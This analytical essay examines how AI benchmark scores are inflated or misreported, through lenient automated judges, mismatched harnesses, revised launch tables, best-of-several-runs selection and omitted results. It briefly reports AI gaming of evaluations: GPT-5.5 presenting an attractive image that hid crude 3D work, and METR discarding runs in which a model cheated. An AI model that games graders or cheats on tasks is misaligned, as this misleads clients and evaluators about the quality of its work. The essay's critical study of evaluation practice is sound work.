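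Grading standards matter almost as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would accept work that a client would reject after opening the 3D file.

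TheoPhysEval avoids most of this difficulty because a program can compare two numbers, but this works only because the contributors had already turned a research question into a calculation with one right answer. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach such a calculation late in a project, after choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking. They report from experience, without measurements, that current agents are bad at choosing problems and at switching to a simpler question when the original one proves too hard.

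A trial of open-ended AI research tested more of these earlier steps. According to R&D World, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. A separate run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes agents that abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. These models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2, but Epoch saw a similar reliance on first attempts in November.

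Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. Many of the physics problems would take an expert about a day, and Astra solved nearly all of them. In the Remote Labor Index, success rates were no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models finished some digital art and programming tasks in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety notes, however, that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, including programming. A long project also gives a model more chances to make an early mistake that makes later work wrong. On a linked set of physics problems, GLM 5.3 made a sign error near the start and carried it into later answers, which largely explains why it did worse with web search than without it.

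Missing context may explain much of the contrast between the physics problems and Epoch's work. The background to a physics problem is mostly in published papers, which the models were trained on. Epoch's standards for a clear chart or an important finding are partly unwritten, and a new employee learns them over months of corrections from colleagues. The models had one attempt and could not ask anyone questions. Letting them revise their work after comments from a colleague would show whether they can learn these standards on the job, as people do.

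## How benchmark results are reported

Most people see benchmark scores in a developer's release table, with one column for each model. The developer may change the set-up between rows, so one column can combine scores from different set-ups of the same model. OpenAI's September table has 26 rows, excluding safety tests, that compare GPT-6 Astra with another company's model. In at least seven of them, the models worked under different conditions.

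| Row | How the conditions differed |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra used the Provider Adapter harness; GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 used the Standard one |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (two rows) | Astra got an extra message asking for clean code |
| ExploitGym | Astra and Sol had no six-hour limit; Claude Fable's scores came from Mythos |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Fable 5's score came from Mythos |
| BenchCAD | The Claude scores reflect three changes to the test |
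| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused |

These differences don't all favour Astra. Using Mythos's scores probably helps Anthropic, because Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable. OpenAI says the time limit hardly mattered because its own models finish quickly. It discloses most of the differences in footnotes, but people who copy a score into a news story or a sales presentation tend to omit the footnote.

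A model's name can refer to more than one system. The table lists the version of Sol that OpenAI offers to developers and in its work tools, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different one.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

The ARC-AGI-3 row caused the most confusion. It lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI changed two settings for Astra. The footnote omits that the other two models ran without those changes, in a harness that keeps much less of a model's earlier work. TNW reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% was then widely repeated, including in its own launch coverage.

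With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which accounts for 55 of the 92 points between them in OpenAI's table. The other 37 come from giving the better harness only to Astra. Astra was a huge improvement either way, but the mismatched figures make it look as if a single new model took the benchmark from almost unsolved to solved. OpenAI knew that the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier it had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two settings.

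That July result also led to a mismatched comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two models used different harnesses and played different games, since Sol's score came from the public set and Opus 5's from the semi-private one. Sol had done better on the public games than on the semi-private ones in the official harness, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

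### The revised launch scores

OpenAI published the Astra announcement shortly after 2 pm on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies and found changes to five metrics. The last column below comes from a copy of the table saved on 5 September.

| Metric and model | First version | That evening | 5 September |
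|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
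| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Fable 5.1's mathematics score also stood at 83% for a while on 4 September. If the test has 41 problems, as the scores suggest, OpenAI credited the same model with 36 correct answers, then 32, then 34, then 36 again.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of "available model performance". This plausibly explains the small changes, but not why a rival's score fell by almost ten points and then came back.

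The company gave conflicting explanations for Sol's two ExploitBench scores. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer figure. In a footnote to the later table, it called the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that customers using the highest setting wouldn't face, which would make 11.5% fairer.

The revisions left the table slightly less favourable to Astra than the first version. The only differences that lasted until 5 September were 0.2 points for Astra and between 1.5 and 1.9 points for each of the two Claude models. TNW thinks the revisions mostly favoured OpenAI. This was partly true of the evening version, which halved the hallucination rate listed for Astra and widened its lead in mathematics, but OpenAI reversed both changes.

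The bigger problem is that OpenAI published no record of its changes to the numbers. A copy of the table made on the evening of the launch still shows a hallucination rate of 2%, with no sign that the company withdrew that figure. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often move in the last hours before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing. He would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

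Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also found that the technical document published with Astra doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is due to chance. On a 100-item test, the difference would be about two errors, which could easily be chance, but on a 10,000-item test it would be 220.

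### The best of several runs

A model's score usually varies between runs of the same test, because its answers involve some randomness. If a developer runs the test several times and reports the highest score, that score reflects luck as well as ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain over the average score depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

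| Runs | Average gain from reporting the best | Gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

A gain of 2.3 points can easily change which model ranks first, though it is too small to turn a weak model into a strong one. Suppose two models are equally good, and one developer reports the best of five runs while the other reports its only run. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the developer with five runs ranks first five times out of six. Over 24 such tests, it would lead on about 20 without having a better model.

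Excluding safety tests, Astra leads every model from other companies in 20 rows of OpenAI's table. The lead is less than 2.3 points in four of them: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, BrowseComp (finding information on the web) and GPQA Diamond. OpenAI hasn't said how many runs it made, and the competitors' scores may also be the best of several runs, so these leads aren't necessarily luck, but they are too small to count as evidence without knowing how many runs were behind the scores.

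OpenAI says that it reports the best score at any effort setting, so its results reflect luck as well as real differences between settings. The choice of setting is rarely visible, but OpenAI apparently replaced one setting's score with another's for ARC-AGI-3. The draft it sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6% for Astra, which matches the score that ARC Prize measured with the adapter at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the score at "high", two settings lower.

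The six settings averaged 98.3%, so choosing the best one added at most 1.6 points here. It could add more on a test where scores are further from the maximum. Reporting the best setting also means the table may not describe any system a customer can use, because a customer has to choose a setting before knowing which does best.

Choosing the best result separately for each question raises the score much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. The team first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games. They then re-ran every game that had scored below 80 with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. The final score was 98.98%. The same procedure with two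 effort settings of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 95.35%.

Repeating games and keeping the better result for each one can raise a score considerably. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each of 25 games, its average score is 80% for a single run, about 84.5% for the better of two complete runs, and 96% for the better of two results on each game. Choosing which games to repeat also requires the official scores, and a user with a real task usually has no such score.

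Zeng and colleagues disclose their selection rule and say that ARC Prize hasn't verified the results. Their harness clearly helped a great deal, since Sol scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness. But the 98.98% came from two models and a selection rule, which is hard to tell from a headline about "frontier models" reaching 99%.

### Missing rows and partial tests

Developers also choose which test results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 40 tests and each wins 20. If one developer publishes all 20 of its model's wins and only five of its losses, that model leads in 80% of the published results, even though every score is accurate.

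Outsiders can seldom see which results a developer left out, but a Dutch copy of OpenAI's announcement includes several tests that are missing from the English table, such as the three easier tiers of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Dutch copy also lists an older Gemini model for the academic tests, so it is probably an earlier draft. The highest score on the easier FrontierMath tiers is 90.2%, below Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier. Readers who saw both rows might have been slower to consider FrontierMath saturated.

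On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the Dutch copy has scores for three Claude models but none for Astra. The English table adds Astra's score of 57.2%, which is one of Astra's clearest losses, so the differences between the two versions don't suggest that OpenAI simply removed bad results.

A reported score can also cover only part of a test. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, covers only the tasks that work without internet access and includes partial credit. OpenAI took the Claude scores from the same subset, but it notes that Anthropic had published results using altered tasks and grading. At least two different tests therefore go by almost the same name, and the scores in the two companies' announcements are not directly comparable.

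### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta made a larger change than the row-by-row ones in OpenAI's table. It advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from the voting site LMArena, but that score came from an experimental version that Meta had adjusted for conversation, which ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customised model.

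Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues then examined the site's records in a 2025 paper, "The Leaderboard Illusion". They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and they argued that private testing unfairly favors companies that can try many versions and publish only the best. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average. LMArena replied that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to test more.

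Equal access doesn't remove the bias, because a small developer may have only one version to submit. But the variants also differ in quality, and picking the one people really prefer is ordinary product development. Fresh votes after release should also gradually correct a score that was partly luck, but only if the company releases the model it tested, which Meta did not do.

### FrontierMath's funding

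OpenAI's relationship with the makers of FrontierMath raised a different concern because it involved access to the questions. Epoch AI created the benchmark from new, unpublished mathematics problems so that models could not have been trained on them. When OpenAI introduced o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day o3 was unveiled. An Epoch AI contractor then complained publicly that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

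OpenAI also had exclusive access to almost all of the questions. Epoch AI apologised for not being more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the questions, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

Access to the questions doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. A company could also use them indirectly, for example to decide which kinds of practice problem its models need, and this would raise the score without contamination in the usual sense. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both score 87.8% on the current version of Tier 4 in OpenAI's table, and Anthropic presumably had no such access, so a model can apparently do very well without it. That makes access less likely to explain most of Astra's 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the funding or the access, and readers would need to know about both to judge the ten-point lead.

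### The case for using each model's own harness

Developers have a good argument against testing every model in the same simple harness. OpenAI's products keep a model's earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests the model in a condition few customers will encounter. OpenAI became suspicious of Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The company says it had been surprised by low scores on a public benchmark before, and had traced them to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

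A common harness can also favour one company by accident. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different general-purpose settings, but found it acceptable as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

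Noqta describes the usual objection that a leaderboard measures engineering budgets instead of models if every laboratory uses its own harness. This is a serious worry when a harness can change scores so much. TNW reports that with a harness from NVIDIA, Claude Opus 5 finished all the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test on which it had scored 30.2%.

The claim that one system can saturate many benchmarks depends on whether Astra uses the same harness in every row of the table. OpenAI could choose the harness that suits Astra best and still support the claim. Astra and Claude need to share a harness only when someone wants to know whether Astra's weights are better than Claude's.

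### What a report would need to include

To support the claim, a developer's report would need five things:

1. One named version of the model, the same one that customers get, with no second model answering refused questions.
2. One configuration for every test, including the harness, the effort setting and any general instructions.
3. A list of tests published before the runs, with a result for each, including the failures.
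4. The harness, the cost and the number of attempts, including the attempts that the developer discarded.
5. An account of any training on similar tasks, and of any access to the questions.

The second requirement might lower a developer's scores very little. If OpenAI had fixed the adapter and maximum effort in advance, Astra would have scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 99.9%. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent figures for most of its other rows, so the effect there is unknown.

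Independent evaluators already meet some of these requirements. Artificial Analysis publishes the list of nine tests in its index, along with their weights and numbers of questions, so a developer can't drop a test on which its model did badly. Five of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight, use private questions. Artificial Analysis also repeats most of the smaller tests three or five times, which reduces the role of luck. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. If a model always gave the same result on 44 of them and had an even chance of passing each of the other 22, its score would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Averaging three runs would reduce that to about 2 points.

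ARC Prize documents each result more fully. It publishes its testing software, the configuration for every model and replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it promises to explain when it leaves out an effort setting. It runs the tests itself because developers choose different questions and prompts, which makes their own figures hard to compare. It accepts money from AI companies, as Epoch AI did, but it names its donors and gives them no access to the hidden tasks. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every individual result.

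ARC Prize's reporting still has gaps. For example, it relies on single runs, and its Results page doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize also says its leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs. Because ARC Prize tests models only on its own benchmarks, even perfect records of its results couldn't establish a claim about many different tests.

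Epoch AI's index covers far more benchmarks, but it uses each model's best result across effort settings. This is reasonable for estimating a model's peak ability, but less suitable for checking whether one fixed configuration can do everything.

Reports also need to include each score's uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model had cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it didn't consider the number a robust measurement. Astra's release table gives most scores to a tenth of a percentage point and includes no intervals.

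No outside evaluator can fully meet the fifth requirement, because only the developer knows what the model was trained on. Even ARC Prize's comparison of public and semi-private scores wouldn't reveal practice on thousands of similar games, because that practice could raise both scores equally. A developer could disclose such practice without releasing any data, for instance by saying whether it had trained the model on games without instructions, and roughly how many, or whether it had bought mathematics problems from the people who write the benchmark.
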